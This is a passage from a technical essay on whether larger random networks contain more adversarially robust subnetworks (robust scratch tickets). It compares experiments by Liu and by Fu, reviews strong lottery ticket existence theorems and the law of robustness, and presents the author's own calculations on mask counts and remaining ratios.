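Both kinds of subnetwork retain less as the task gets harder. One would expect this if ResNet-34 were less overparameterised for the harder datasets, as Ramanujan and colleagues argued for ImageNet. The share that RSTs retain falls from 81% on CIFAR-10 to 60% on CIFAR-100. The number of weights per training image cannot explain this drop, because ResNet-34 has about 425 on both datasets. It seems that overparameterisation should instead be judged against the size of network that the task requires.

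The perturbation limits complicate the comparison. The harder datasets have lower limits, which make attacks weaker and should favour those datasets. But an ImageNet100 image has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, so an attacker can make a total change about twelve times as large even though each value can move only a quarter as far. Dividing by the trained network's accuracy removes part of this problem, because that network is attacked under the same limit. The shares also fall in the rows without an attack, where the limits don't apply.

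Those rows also suggest that robustness requires a larger network. On ImageNet100, the binary subnetwork retains 91% of the trained network's accuracy without an attack, but only 61% under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that support this, in which ordinary accuracy levels off before robust accuracy as networks grow. The one-step attack that all the methods used during training on ImageNet100 could also explain the gap. If training with a weak attack harms a mask search more than it harms weight training, the subnetwork would retain a smaller share of the robust accuracy even if the network were large enough.

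The comparison also depends on which trained network is used as the baseline. Liu and colleagues also trained the full ResNet-34 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that gives up some natural accuracy for robustness, and obtained a robust accuracy of 49.07% on CIFAR-10 and 35.28% on CIFAR-100. The binary subnetwork retains 92% of the robust accuracy of the better trained network on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. By this measure, it no longer outperforms full training on CIFAR-10, and it no longer retains less on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. The RST still retains less on CIFAR-100 (60%) than on CIFAR-10 (71%). The evidence that binary subnetworks suffer on harder tasks therefore comes mainly from ImageNet100.

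### Small trained networks with as many weights

A subnetwork could do badly on a hard dataset because the random network offers too little choice, or because 213,000 weights are too few for the task. For comparison, Liu and colleagues built small versions of ResNet-34 with the same layers but fewer channels and trained all their weights. One has 201,078 weights, distributed across the layers roughly as in the binary subnetwork. Its layers have 23 to 29 channels, compared with 64 to 512 in the full ResNet-34.

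Without an attack, this small network also retains less of the full network's accuracy on harder datasets (97%, 86% and 72%). Its weights are not selected from a random network, so the lost accuracy must be due to its size. Some of the decline in the subnetworks presumably has the same cause, and a larger random network would not prevent it if the search still kept only 213,000 weights.

The binary subnetwork outperforms the small trained network on every dataset, and its lead is larger on harder tasks. Without an attack, it leads by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on ImageNet100. Under AutoAttack, it scores 45.06% against 42.01% on CIFAR-10, and 34.83% against 28.46% on CIFAR-100. Choosing 213,000 weights from 21 million random ones therefore works better than training about as many from scratch. By this measure, a large random network is more useful on harder tasks, even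 though its subnetworks fall further behind the full trained network there.

RSTs do not show the same advantage at a remaining ratio of 1%. They score 34.95% on CIFAR-10 and 21.96% on CIFAR-100, while the small trained network with the same distribution of weights across layers scores 38.81% and 27.68%. The search used by Fu and colleagues therefore does not meet even the easier standard of matching a trained network of the same size. Both searches selected from 21.3 million random weights, so the size of the random network cannot explain the difference between them.

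### ResNet18, ResNet-34 and ResNet50

Liu and colleagues also varied the network on CIFAR-10, again keeping 1% of the weights and testing with AutoAttack.

| Random network | Approximate weights kept | RST | Binary subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 112,000 | 31.98% | 39.65% |
| ResNet-34 | 213,000 | 34.95% | 45.06% |
| ResNet50 | 235,000 | 35.40% | 42.72% |

Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 raises robust accuracy by 3.0 points for RSTs and 5.4 points for binary subnetworks. The next increase in size raises it by only half a point for RSTs and lowers it by 2.3 points for binary subnetworks, so the largest network does not always give the most robust subnetwork.

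However, ResNet-50 is a poor test of size because it has only about a tenth more weights than ResNet-34 and a different design. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are built from pairs of layers with 3 by 3 kernels, whereas ResNet-50 uses groups of three layers, two of which have 1 by 1 kernels. Removing the single weight in a 1 by 1 kernel cuts the connection between two channels, but a 3 by 3 kernel can lose several weights and still connect them. This might make the design less suited to extreme pruning, though there is no sign of this in RSTs. The search settings could also be responsible. Liu and colleagues ran their ablations on ResNet-34, where a small change in the rule for dividing weights between layers could change the result by two to three points. They report no error bars for the comparison between architectures.

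Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 is a better test because the two networks have the same kinds of layer and the same widths. But ResNet-34 is nearly twice as deep, and when 1% of each network's weights are kept, its subnetwork has nearly twice as many weights. Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments nearly removes the second difference by keeping only 0.5% of ResNet-34, or about 106,000 weights. That subnetwork had a robust accuracy of 40.97%, compared with 39.65% for the ResNet-18 subnetwork, which has about 112,000 weights. With the number of kept weights nearly equal, the larger network's lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 1.3.

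Most of the apparent benefit of ResNet-34 therefore comes from keeping more weights. The remaining 1.3 points could reflect having more weights to choose from, the extra depth or chance. Fu and colleagues found a much larger difference, 6.4 points, between two subnetworks with 2.2 million weights each. However, the larger of the random networks they came from had four times as many weights as the smaller, rather than twice as many, and was wider as well as deeper.

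### When the search is the limit

A poor result does not prove that the random network was too small, because the search may have missed a better subnetwork. Christopherson and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their small FashionMNIST network. When edge-popup had to remove 95% of the random weights, the subnetworks it found averaged 60.6% accuracy. They also ran movement pruning, which trains the weights while deciding which to remove. They then applied the resulting masks to the original random weights, and these subnetworks averaged 71.9%.

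Both methods started from the same random networks, so those networks contained better subnetworks than edge-popup had found. Movement pruning's accuracy varied between the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, but its average lead was 11 points. With 90% of the weights removed, movement pruning reached 76.3%, slightly less than edge-popup. Edge-popup seems to fail mainly when few weights remain, and Liu and colleagues keep only 1% in their experiments.

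The ResNet-34 results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. With signed Kaiming constant weights and the same share kept in every layer, Liu and colleagues' own implementation reached 36.88% under AutoAttack. Keeping a larger share in small layers and normalising the final outputs raised this to 45.01%, about the same as with weights of +1 and −1, without changing the network's size or the remaining ratio. The 81% that RSTs retain on CIFAR-10 is therefore not the most that a subnetwork of a random ResNet-34 can retain, and the 33% on ImageNet100 may not be either. Liu and colleagues may also have run the RST search for fewer epochs than their own search.

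When a very low remaining ratio gives a poor result, changing the number of weights kept in each layer is a better first remedy than using a larger network. It adds no computation per run, whereas doubling the network's width roughly quadruples the computation in every step of the search.

### An experiment that would isolate size

Ramanujan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of size, though only for natural accuracy. They used Conv4, a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They widened every layer by the same factor and lowered the remaining ratio to keep the same number of weights. For example, a subnetwork with 50% of the original Conv4's weights has about 12.5% of the weights of a Conv4 twice as wide. Accuracy rose with width for all three subnetwork sizes they tested, which were 30%, 50% and 70% of the original network. Depth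 and dataset were constant too, so the improvement must come from the wider random network.

The same experiment with perturbed images would show whether robust accuracy behaves in the same way, but it would need to keep the number of subnetwork weights constant in each layer, not just in total. The first layer of Conv4 has only three input channels, so its number of weights only doubles when the width doubles, while that of most other layers quadruples. At four times the original width, a subnetwork with the same total number of weights as the original 50% subnetwork would keep about 3% of the network's weights, and its first layer would have about 216 weights instead of 864. An adversarial search may be unstable in layers with so few weights, which could hide a benefit of width.

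Even then, a wider network both gives the search more random weights to choose from and has more channels over which to spread the kept ones. The extra channels could matter by themselves. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020), Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari trained networks after removing some of their connections at random. They widened the networks while keeping the number of weights constant, and found that performance depended mainly on width, provided that the networks still fitted their training data well. No search had chosen the connections, so a larger choice of connections cannot explain the result. This effect of width may also help to explain why a binary subnetwork of ResNet-34 beats a trained network with as many weights but far fewer channels.

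A control could separate the effect of width from the effect of having more weights to choose from. A network four times as wide has about sixteen times as many weights. Before the search, the experimenter would permanently remove a random fifteen-sixteenths of the weights in each large layer, and a correspondingly smaller fraction in the first and last layers. The search would then have as many weights to choose from as in the original network, but four times as many channels. If the subnetwork were still as robust as one chosen from all the wide network's weights, width would explain the gain. If its robust accuracy fell back to the original network's level, the larger choice of weights would explain it.

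Existing theory does not predict the outcome. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) points out that earlier theorems did not relate the size of the random network to the sparsity of the subnetwork inside it. They therefore do not specify how much larger the network must be if the subnetwork may keep only a given number of weights.

The experiment should also vary the difficulty of the task by changing the perturbation limit while keeping the dataset fixed. On CIFAR-10, limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 give three tasks with the same images and classes. For each limit, the experimenter would adversarially train one fixed reference network and then find the smallest random network whose subnetwork matches it under AutoAttack. If robustness depends on overparameterisation relative to the task, the required width should increase with the limit. Several random seeds would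 be necessary, since the difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at equal weight counts was only 1.3 points. Repeating the comparison with a second search method would also help, because edge-popup might get worse as the remaining ratio falls and make wide networks look less useful than they are.

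## Why a larger random network should contain a robust subnetwork

The experiments on network size don't explain why a larger random network should help, but two bodies of theory suggest reasons. Existence theorems show that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates a given smaller network. The law of robustness gives the minimum size a family of functions needs to contain one that fits the training data and changes smoothly with its input. Both results need an extra step before they apply to robust scratch tickets, because the existence theorems cover a network's outputs but not its robustness, and the law mostly concerns trained networks.

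### Imitating a target network by pruning

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof of the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Their target $F$ is any ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $l$ layers and $h$ units per layer whose weights are not too large. The random network has $2l$ layers, with weights uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it contains a subnetwork $G$ such that

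$$\sup_{\|x\|_2\le 1}|G(x)-F(x)|\le\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is the permitted error, which the user can choose. The guarantee covers every input of length at most 1, including adversarial ones.

The proof constructs a subnetwork that imitates the target one connection at a time. A connection with weight $w$ turns a value $x$ into $wx$. The random network does the same through an extra layer of hidden units, which is why it has to be twice as deep. Because ReLU (written $\sigma$) blocks negative values, the proof uses the identity $wx = \sigma(wx) - \sigma(-wx)$, with one hidden unit handling positive inputs and another handling negative ones. If the extra layer has enough random units, two of them will have nearly the right weights, and the mask keeps those two and removes the rest.

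This takes an enormous number of units. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, quote the explicit requirement for each extra layer:

$$h^2\left\lceil \frac{64\,l^2h^3}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{2h^2l}{\delta}\right\rceil .$$

For a target with three layers of 100 units, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, that comes to about $9\times10^{15}$ units per layer. The subnetwork is small, with as many weights as the target up to a constant factor. The theorem proves that good subnetworks exist, but the width it requires is far too large to explain why Ramanujan and colleagues found one in a random network only about three times the size of the trained network it matched.

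The mask must also be able to remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that removing only whole units from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training just its last layer. Networks restricted in either way need exponentially many units, or exponentially large weights, to approximate even a single ReLU unit.

### Adding up random weights

Most of the required overparameterisation comes from looking for a single random value close to each target weight. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a given target, so a 99% chance of at least one hit takes about 460 draws. Combining several random values to approximate the target takes far fewer draws.

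Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random values are 0.47, 0.18 and −0.35. The closest single value is 0.18, which misses by 0.12, but all three add up to exactly 0.30. Three values have eight subset sums, counting the empty subset: −0.35, −0.17, 0, 0.12, 0.18, 0.30, 0.47 and 0.65. Each additional value doubles the number of sums. With 21 uniform draws there are about 2.1 million sums, and on average nearly 9,000 of them lie within 0.01 of the target.

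These sums share terms, so counting them does not prove that one will always be close enough. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem by George Lueker to prove this. With $C\ln(2/\min\{\eta,\delta\})$ uniform draws, where $C$ is a constant, the subset sums come within $\eta$ of every target between −0.5 and 0.5, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of draws, whereas it would double the number needed if a single draw had to match the target by itself.

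A network has only one connection between any two units, so adding three weights takes three paths through the extra layer. Each path multiplies the signal by the product of its two weights. The 0.47 in the example could be 0.94 × 0.50, and the −0.35 could be 0.70 × −0.50. These three paths handle positive inputs, and other paths handle negative ones. The hidden units attached to one input can serve every output, because each has a separate weight to each output. This sharing keeps the extra layer from growing with the square of $h$.

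For a target with $h$ units in every layer, the extra layers then need only

$$C\,h\,\ln\frac{h^2l}{\min\{\eta,\delta\}}$$

units. In the example with 100 units per layer, the logarithm is about 15, so the width is $1{,}500\,C$ instead of $9\times10^{15}$. A single random network of this size contains an imitation of every target with the given layout at once.

Pensia and colleagues tested the principle on a two-layer network that classified 97.19% of handwritten digits correctly. They gave each of its 397,000 weights its own set of about 21 random values and had an optimisation program choose the best subset. The rebuilt network had the same accuracy and used about 3.7 million random values, or roughly nine for each target weight, presumably the ones the program selected from each set of 21. The drawback of subset sums is that the subnetwork needs several weights for each target weight,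 although the random network can be much smaller.

Orseau and colleagues independently reached a logarithmic bound by approximating each weight as a sum of pieces, much as binary notation does. For example, 0.30 is approximately 0.25 + 0.03125 + 0.015625, and each further binary digit roughly halves the largest possible error. They draw the random weights from a distribution with density proportional to $1/|w|$, which produces many small values, so that pieces of every size are equally easy to find. Because random values only approximate the pieces, the proof uses powers of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

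| | Malach and colleagues | Pensia and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the extra layers | polynomial in $d$, $h$, $l$ and $1/\eta$ | about $h\ln(h^2l/\min\{\eta,\delta\})$ | about $\ln(hl/\eta)$ units per target weight |
| Depth | $2l$ | $2l$ | $2l$ |
| Random weights | uniform | uniform, normal, or any mixture with a uniform part | density proportional to $1/\lvert w\rvert$ |
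| Limits on the target | no layer lengthens its input; each weight is small | no layer lengthens its input | bounded weights; a milder bound if no layer lengthens its input |

The condition that no layer lengthens its input stops small errors from growing as they pass through the network. Orseau and colleagues calculate how accurate each weight must be with and without it. For three layers of 100 units and a final error of 0.1, each weight must be correct to about 16 binary digits with the condition and about 36 without it, in the worst case. Without the condition, finding a single random weight close enough to each target weight would be impractical, but building each target weight from binary pieces takes only about twice as many random weights as with the condition.

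None of the three theorems covers the signed Kaiming constant that Fu and colleagues used, because its weights take only two values per layer. If the weights in two successive layers are ±1/16, every path contributes ±1/256. The closest sum to 0.30 is 77/256, or 0.3008, and extra paths cannot bring it closer. Reaching that sum takes at least 77 paths, compared with three in the earlier example. Wider layers have smaller Kaiming constants, which put the possible sums closer together, so width should still help, but these theorems do not establish how much.

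### From equal outputs to equal robustness

The following derivation is the author's own and not a published theorem. It uses the winning margin, which is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the largest other output. Suppose that a robust target network $F$ classifies an image $x$ as class $y$, and that its margin exceeds $\gamma$ for every permitted perturbation:

$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_k(x+\delta)>\gamma\quad\text{for all } k\neq y \text{ and all } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

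(From here on, $\delta$ is the perturbation again and not a failure probability.) Suppose also that every output of the subnetwork $G$ stays within $\gamma/2$ of the target's on the same inputs. Then

$$G_y \;\ge\; F_y-\tfrac{\gamma}{2} \;>\; F_k+\tfrac{\gamma}{2} \;\ge\; G_k ,$$

so the subnetwork also chooses class $y$, whatever the perturbation.

For example, suppose the closest an attacker can bring the target's outputs is 2.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog". If the subnetwork's outputs are always within 0.35 of the target's, it scores "cat" at least 1.65 and "dog" at most 1.55 under that attack, so it still predicts "cat". The subnetwork's robust accuracy is therefore at least the share of test images on which the target has a margin above $\gamma$ throughout the box of permitted perturbations. This holds for every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented.

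The existence theorems provide the required accuracy once the inputs are rescaled. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, while the theorems cover lengths up to 1. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without biases by 55 scales its output by 55, and the approximation error grows by the same factor. Setting $\eta$ to about $\gamma/111$ is therefore enough. For a 100-by-100 layer in a three-layer target, the logarithm in the bound of Pensia and colleagues is then about 17 if $\gamma$ is 0.1 and about 22 if $\gamma$ is 0.001, so a target with a margin a hundred times smaller needs a random network only about a quarter wider.

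A random network thus needs to be hardly any larger to imitate a robust network than to imitate an ordinary network of the same size. But the robust target itself probably has to be bigger, judging by the small networks that failed under adversarial training. This would explain why a random network large enough for ordinary accuracy may still be too small for robust accuracy.

The derivation does not give a usable width, because the constant $C$ is unspecified, nobody knows how small a robust target network for CIFAR-10 can be, and the theorems above concern fully connected networks without batch normalisation. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an extension to convolutional networks but says it is still unclear exactly how much larger the random network must be. Random networks well below the theoretical size may also contain robust subnetworks, since a subnetwork can be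 robust without resembling any smaller network weight by weight.

A search may also fail to find the right mask. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. Such an algorithm would also find the best two-layer network for any data, which researchers believe is infeasible. This worst-case result does not rule out searches that work well on photographs. But Pensia and colleagues found that edge-popup's accuracy differed between random networks with about the same number of weights but different layouts, so the search depends on more than the number of weights.

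### The law of robustness

The existence theorems give a network size sufficient to imitate a target. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a size necessary for robustness. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the maximum rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If $L$ is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

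Their theorem concerns $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ and a family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters. The labels contain some randomness that the inputs cannot predict, with variance $s^2$. Suppose a function in the family fits the training labels with a mean squared error of at most $s^2-\tau$, so that it has partly memorised the noise. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

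$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Fitting $n$ labels normally takes about $n$ parameters, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant $L$ of about 1, takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of dimension 3,072, so a smooth fit would take about 154 million parameters. With only 50,000 parameters, $L$ would be of order $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.

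The proof rests on a property called isoperimetry. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the labels are random and equal to −1 or +1, such a function can hardly produce both values often. Its chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most

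$$N e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\,\ln N-nd/L^2} .$$

A smooth fit is therefore unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A family with $p$ adjustable parameters is infinite, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates it well enough. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to $p$.

The requirement of $nd$ parameters cannot be raised much, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with only $n(d+1)$. They place a small bump of the right height at each training point, which takes $d+1$ numbers per point. The law also applies to a small network distilled from a large robust one. It covers only functions that fit the training data better than the noise level, so it does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

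Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The images have 784 pixels, but they vary in far fewer independent ways. If this effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that one to ten million parameters are needed. That is at least five times the size at which the jump occurred, but it overlaps the range from 200,000 to 3 million over which robust accuracy was still rising. Fitting the data without robustness should take only about 60,000 parameters, which is below that range. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters.

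Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry, and weaker assumptions give weaker laws. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and obtains a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for inputs in a bounded region. On CIFAR-10 this is $50{,}000^{1/3072}$, or 1.004, so even many more images would barely change the bound. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. The original bound still holds if a complexity term, which is at least the number of parameters, is at most 61 times the number of examples. A ResNet18 has more than 220 weights per CIFAR-10 image, so the full-strength result does not apply to it.

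The law shows that small families must fail, but a network can be large enough and still not be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-features models are not robust at any size, while another simplified model of neural networks becomes robust once it has about $nd$ parameters.

### A version for classifiers

Lipschitz constants are an awkward measure for a classifier, whose answer jumps from one class to another at a boundary. Even the scores behind the answer are a poor guide, because doubling all of them doubles the Lipschitz constant without changing any answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. For a finite family $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers with two classes, they prove that, with high probability,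 every classifier that fits the training data too well has stability

$$S(f) \;<\; \frac{3K}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{nd}} ,$$

unless an alternative term that shrinks as the dimension grows is larger. Here $K$ is an unspecified constant and $c$ describes how closely the data obey isoperimetry. "Too well" means that the share of training errors is at least $\tau$ below the true error rate of the best classifier in the family. The theorem assumes that even this best classifier errs on at least a share $\tau$ of all inputs and that $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is at least $n$, along with some mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the classes. High stability then requires $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ to be of order $nd$.

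To test the prediction, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They kept the networks that reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images. They measured stability by running attacks of increasing size on each image until the network's answer changed, then averaging the sizes at which it changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. The same happened on MNIST when the units could output only two values, which makes the network's scores discontinuous.

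The measurements probably overstate stability, because an attack can miss a closer adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks classified only about 50% of test images correctly. On synthetic data from normal distributions, stability rose with width when the variance was small, but with a larger variance it fell again in the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry, but they say confirming it would require testing more widths and harder datasets.

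### Counting masks

The finite version of the law fits mask searches unusually well. A random network with fixed weights and $N$ positions contains only finitely many subnetworks, so there is no need to approximate a continuous family by a grid. The calculation that follows is again the author's own. If the mask keeps a share $r$ of the weights, the logarithm of the number of possible masks is approximately

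$$\ln\binom{N}{rN}\approx N\big[-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)\big] .$$

ResNet18 has 11.17 million weights. At a remaining ratio of 20%, the bracket is 0.50, so there are about $e^{5.6\text{ million}}$ masks. The logarithm of this number, 5.6 million, takes the place of the number of parameters in the law. It is about 112 times the number of CIFAR-10 training images but about 1/27 of $nd$. By this measure, the subnetworks have ample capacity to fit the labels, but the law would allow a larger family to fit them more smoothly. A larger random network has more masks at the same remaining ratio, so the maximum possible smoothness should increase with network size.

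*No Free Prune* (2024), by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, supports counting a mask as capacity. It replaces the number of parameters in the law with an effective count, which adds the information that the mask carries about the training data. A mask chosen without using the data adds nothing, while a learned mask can add at most the logarithm of the number of possible masks, which in the example is 5.6 million nats, or about 8 million bits. A robust scratch ticket has no trained weights, so nearly all of its effective count must come from the mask. In the paper's experiments, subnetworks from methods that train the full network on the data had more capacity than equally sparse subnetworks pruned before training.

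Wu and colleagues use this capacity to compress photographs. They learn a mask for a small random network so that the masked network reproduces the photograph. The receiver regenerates the random weights from a shared seed, so the sender transmits the mask, which takes at most one bit per weight, and some further data about the image. A trained weight typically takes more than 13 bits.

However, the mask count does not predict robust accuracy. The table lists mask counts alongside AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for robust scratch tickets. The count for WideResNet32 assumes 45 million weights. The ResNet-34 result comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Fu and colleagues.

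| Random network | Weights kept | Logarithm of the mask count | Share of $nd$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet32 | 10% | 14.6 million | 9.5% | 43.91% |
| WideResNet32 | 5% | 8.9 million | 5.8% | 48.90% |
| ResNet18 | 20% | 5.6 million | 3.6% | 42.55% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 2.2 million | 1.4% | 45.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 1% | 1.2 million | 0.8% | 34.95% |

At a remaining ratio of 5%, the larger network has more masks and is more robust, as the law suggests. But in both networks that appear twice, the ratio with more masks gives the less robust subnetwork. The number of possible masks limits how well the best one could perform, but the measured accuracy depends on which mask the search finds.

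The limit is also too loose to be useful here. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite families includes an explicit constant of 10,000, so a logarithm of 5.6 million rules out only Lipschitz constants below about 0.05, even if $\tau$ and $c$ are both 1. Typical inputs are about 1.4 apart in the theorem's units, so any function that outputs −1 for one and +1 for another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. For the theorem to rule out a Lipschitz constant of 1, the logarithm would have to be below about 15,000.

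The comparison with 154 million also depends on taking the dimension $d$ to be the full number of pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's were below 112, the masks of ResNet18 would already exceed $nd$ at a remaining ratio of 20%, and the apparent shortage of capacity would disappear. The law also assumes that the subnetwork fits its training labels with error below the noise level. A subnetwork that classifies only 79% of unmodified test images correctly may not meet this condition, since adversarial training often leaves errors on the training images too.

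The law differs from the experiments in two further, less obvious ways. It measures a perturbation by its overall length, whereas the experiments limit the change in each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold for per-pixel limits but do not prove it. The second difference is that the law requires the family of subnetworks to be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The random weights meet this condition, but batch normalisation does not, because it takes each channel's mean and variance from the training images.

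### Robustness on new images

Robust accuracy concerns perturbed test images, whereas the law connects smoothness with the fit to unperturbed training images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. They consider functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ and perturbations of length at most $\rho$, and they compare the worst-case squared error on the training data with that on new data. If the ordinary training error is $e$, the difference between the two is at least

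$$s^2-\big(\sqrt{e}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

The expected error of any function on new data is at least the noise variance $s^2$, and perturbations can only increase it. On the training data, a perturbation changes the output by at most $L\rho$. If the noise variance is 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and $L\rho$ is 0.1, then the worst-case training error is at most $(0.3+0.1)^2=0.16$. The worst-case error on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.09. A smooth function that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data. If $L\rho$ rises to 0.2, this argument no longer guarantees a gap.

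More and colleagues derive lower bounds on $L$ from this gap. For the whole family of smooth functions, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as without isoperimetry. When they restrict the family to functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbations. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so the work does not show that larger networks generalise better under attack. It applies only to squared error, and the paper reports no experiments.

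The restricted bound is also vacuous for data like CIFAR-10. It requires $\tau$, which is less than 1, to exceed $2C_d\,n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ is the input dimension (3072 for CIFAR-10) and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on $d$. If $C_d$ is at least 1, $n$ would have to exceed $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. Even if $d$ could be replaced by an effective dimension of 40, the bound would require about a trillion images.

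## How many weights to keep, and in what pattern

The experimenter sets the remaining ratio before the search begins. The search fails if the mask keeps every weight, because the network stays random, or if it keeps too few, because the subnetwork is too small for the task. Fu and colleagues found that subnetworks with 5% to 40% of the weights came close to the adversarially trained dense network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For example, a subnetwork with 20% of ResNet18's weights scored 2.08 points lower in robust accuracy and 2.43 points lower in natural accuracy than the dense network on CIFAR-10.

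These subnetworks kept the same share of weights in every layer, and the mask could drop any individual weight. Changing either rule can change robust accuracy by ten points or more and can also change which ratio is best.

### Why both extremes fail

A calculation for a single unit, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how quickly a mask should become less useful when it keeps too few or too many weights. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, its weights are +1 or −1 at random, and the task requires a particular sign on each input. About 50 of the weights will have the right sign. If a mask keeps 20 weights, all of them can be correct. If it keeps 70, it has to include about 20 wrong ones, which cancel about 20 of the correct ones. If it keeps all 100, the right and wrong weights roughly cancel.

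The cosine of the angle between the masked weights and the wanted ones measures how well they match. It is 1 if they agree up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated. For a remaining ratio $r$, the best mask reaches

$$\cos = \sqrt{r}\ \text{ if } r\le\tfrac12, \qquad \cos=\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{r}}\ \text{ if } r>\tfrac12 .$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for wanted weights drawn from a normal distribution, so that some inputs matter much more than others.

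| Weights kept | Best match, all inputs equally important | Best match, importance varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best ratio is 50% when all inputs are equally important and about 27% when they are not. The curve for the second case also has a broad plateau, similar to the range Fu and colleagues report. Because real networks have many layers and the calculation ignores attacks, the calculation can explain the shape of the curve but not the actual accuracies.

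It also suggests that a mask is still useful at a remaining ratio of 70%. Fu and colleagues describe subnetworks above about 60% as close to the original random networks, which mostly guess. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their own AutoAttack results at 70% are more than four times as high:

| Weights kept | ResNet18, AutoAttack | WideResNet32, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.75% | 48.90% |
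| 10% | 45.30% | 43.91% |
| 20% | 42.55% | 46.80% |
| 30% | 45.14% | 48.91% |
| 50% | 42.19% | 48.28% |
| 70% | 42.18% | 44.46% |
| 100%, adversarially trained | 46.39% | 49.66% |

The ResNet18 subnetwork with 70% of the weights scores 42.18%, only about four points below the trained network, so the drop to chance level must happen when more than 70% of the weights are kept.

The table does not show a clear peak either. ResNet18 dips at 20% and recovers at 30%, and the same dip appears under CW-Inf, another gradient-based attack, so the 20% subnetwork probably is less robust than its neighbours. The 43.91% for WideResNet32 at 10% looks more like an error. When Fu and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 12/255, the other WideResNet32 subnetworks lost between three and six points, but this one lost only 0.24. Under CW-Inf it scores 51.47%, almost the same as the subnetworks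 at 5% and 20%. If the figure is wrong, keeping 10% of WideResNet32's weights instead of 5% may not lower the score by five points, and the 10% subnetwork may beat the trained ResNet18 under AutoAttack, as it does under PGD-20.

### What a sparse subnetwork costs in theory

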